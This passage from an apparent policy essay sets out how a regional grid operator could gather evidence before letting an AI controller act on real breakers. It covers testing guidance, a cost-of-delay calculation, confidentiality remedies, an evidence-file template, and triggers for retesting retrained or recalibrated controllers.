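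In their advice on testing, the agencies do not define "sufficient" or say how closely the test system must match the real one. They advise operators to set thresholds for switching back to systems without AI, and warn that problems with AI in direct control can escalate before staff notice. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for industrial equipment. All of this is guidance, so the decision remains with the operator. The agencies acknowledge that current AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the safety standards that infrastructure requires.

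In North America, human operators certified by NERC are responsible for real-time decisions about the main grid. This arrangement suits the stage when an AI controller only gives advice, but it offers little help in judging software that acts before an operator could respond. NERC's modelling standards require planners to check their grid model against real disturbances, but a planner could meet them without checking how the model's remaining errors would affect a learned controller.

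### Cost, delay and confidentiality

Most of the evidence proposed here can be collected without staged tests, which cost a power station's owner revenue by taking it off-line. Recorders work while plants run normally, and shadow mode needs little more than a data feed and a computer. Operators can fairly object to the expense of the staff who investigate each failed prediction and of planned islanding, which an operator might afford only once every few years.

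Delay is a stronger objection. A controller that would prevent blackouts prevents none while it waits for approval. Suppose the old scheme fails in 10 per cent of emergencies. The operator is 80 per cent sure that the new controller would fail in 5 per cent, but fears that otherwise the simulator is wrong and the controller would fail in 30 per cent. At two emergencies a year:

| | If the simulator is right | If the simulator is wrong |
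|---|---|---|
| Change in blackouts per year | 0.1 fewer | 0.4 more |
| Probability | 80% | 20% |
| Contribution to the average | 0.08 fewer | 0.08 more |

On average, immediate deployment would not reduce blackouts, so waiting for evidence would not add any. At 95 per cent confidence, it would prevent 0.095 blackouts a year and cause 0.02, so each year of delay would mean an expected 0.075 more blackouts. In that case, the operator should shorten the stages least likely to change the decision. Some stages can also overlap. For example, registered predictions and shadow mode can run in the same year.

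A clear route to approval might save time. Sarmas and colleagues argue that many AI tools for energy stall between the laboratory and deployment, at levels 4 to 6 of a nine-level scale of technical readiness, because developers lack adequate ways to test and validate them.

Confidentiality is the hardest of these objections to answer fully. An attacker could use a file that proves a grid model accurate to find the grid's weak points, and CISA warns that network diagrams and safety information stay useful to attackers for a long time. Outside testers can work on the utility's premises and publish only scores. A developer can register a prediction by submitting a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the prediction file. The code reveals nothing useful about a large file, but it changes if anyone alters a single digit.

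Sarmas and colleagues offer another remedy in EnerTEF, where several sites can train a model together while each keeps its raw data and shares only the model's parameters. This reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The CISA guidance points out that a model can retain traces of the measurements used to train it, so a utility should treat the shared parameters as sensitive too.

### An evidence file for the regional grid

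Before connecting the controller to real breakers, the regional operator could require a file like this one. The thresholds are illustrative.

| Part of the file | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Claim | The named emergencies, the range of demand and the actions the controller may take |
| Versions | Fingerprints of the policy, simulator and safety checker, with the date of each list of settings |
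| Simulator record | Every registered prediction, including failures, with no more than four misses in the latest 20 |
| Simulated tests | Results for the 10,000 emergencies, the score of a simple rule on the same set, and results from a second simulator that the developer has never used |
| Range of validity | Tests in which any fitted part of the simulator left its tested range, listed as unproven |
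| Outside supplies | Critical feeders confirmed by the gas, water and telecom companies, and limits on missing readings |
| Fallback | Measured takeover times, and the emergencies that the fallback could not handle |
| Field log | Every command, rejected recommendation and fallback takeover, sorted by policy version |
| Open doubts | Premises that still lack evidence, and the name of the person who accepted each risk |

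Some doubts will probably always remain. For this grid, they would include cascading failures and any emergency more severe than those on record. The operator could still approve the controller for the other cases, and for the doubtful ones either keep the old scheme or have someone decide openly on weaker evidence.

The file describes one controller on one grid at one time, so it also needs triggers for retesting.

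| Change | What the operator repeats |
|---|---|
| The developer retrains the policy | All simulated tests, a replay of every recorded emergency, then a new period in shadow mode |
| Engineers correct the simulator | Past registered events in the old and new versions, then all simulated tests |
| A power plant changes its firmware or protection settings | A check of the settings in the field, then every test that involves the plant |
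| A new line, power station or large data center connects | Simulated tests on the new layout, with reduced authority until the first few disturbances match predictions |
| A telecom link or its backup supply changes | Tests with delayed and missing readings |
| A registered prediction fails badly | An investigation before the controller gains any more authority |
| Twelve months pass without any of these | A comparison with recent recordings, and a review of the critical feeders |

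European law is looser about when a system must be reassessed. Article 43 of the AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but if a system keeps learning in service, changes that its provider described in advance do not count as substantial. A provider could describe monthly retraining in the original file and then retrain every month without a new assessment. Operators should require a new assessment of every retrained policy, even if the provider described the retraining in advance.

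Small changes also need a combined limit. NERC's Eric Allen warned the NASPI workshop that a few discrepancies that seem insignificant alone can add up to large errors in a system-wide model. If only changes above 100 megawatts required a retest, fifteen solar plants of 10 megawatts each could change their settings without triggering one. The operator should therefore keep a running total of the megawatts changed since the last full test, and retest when it reaches 100. If nobody completes the retest within, say, 30 days, the controller should automatically return to advisory mode.
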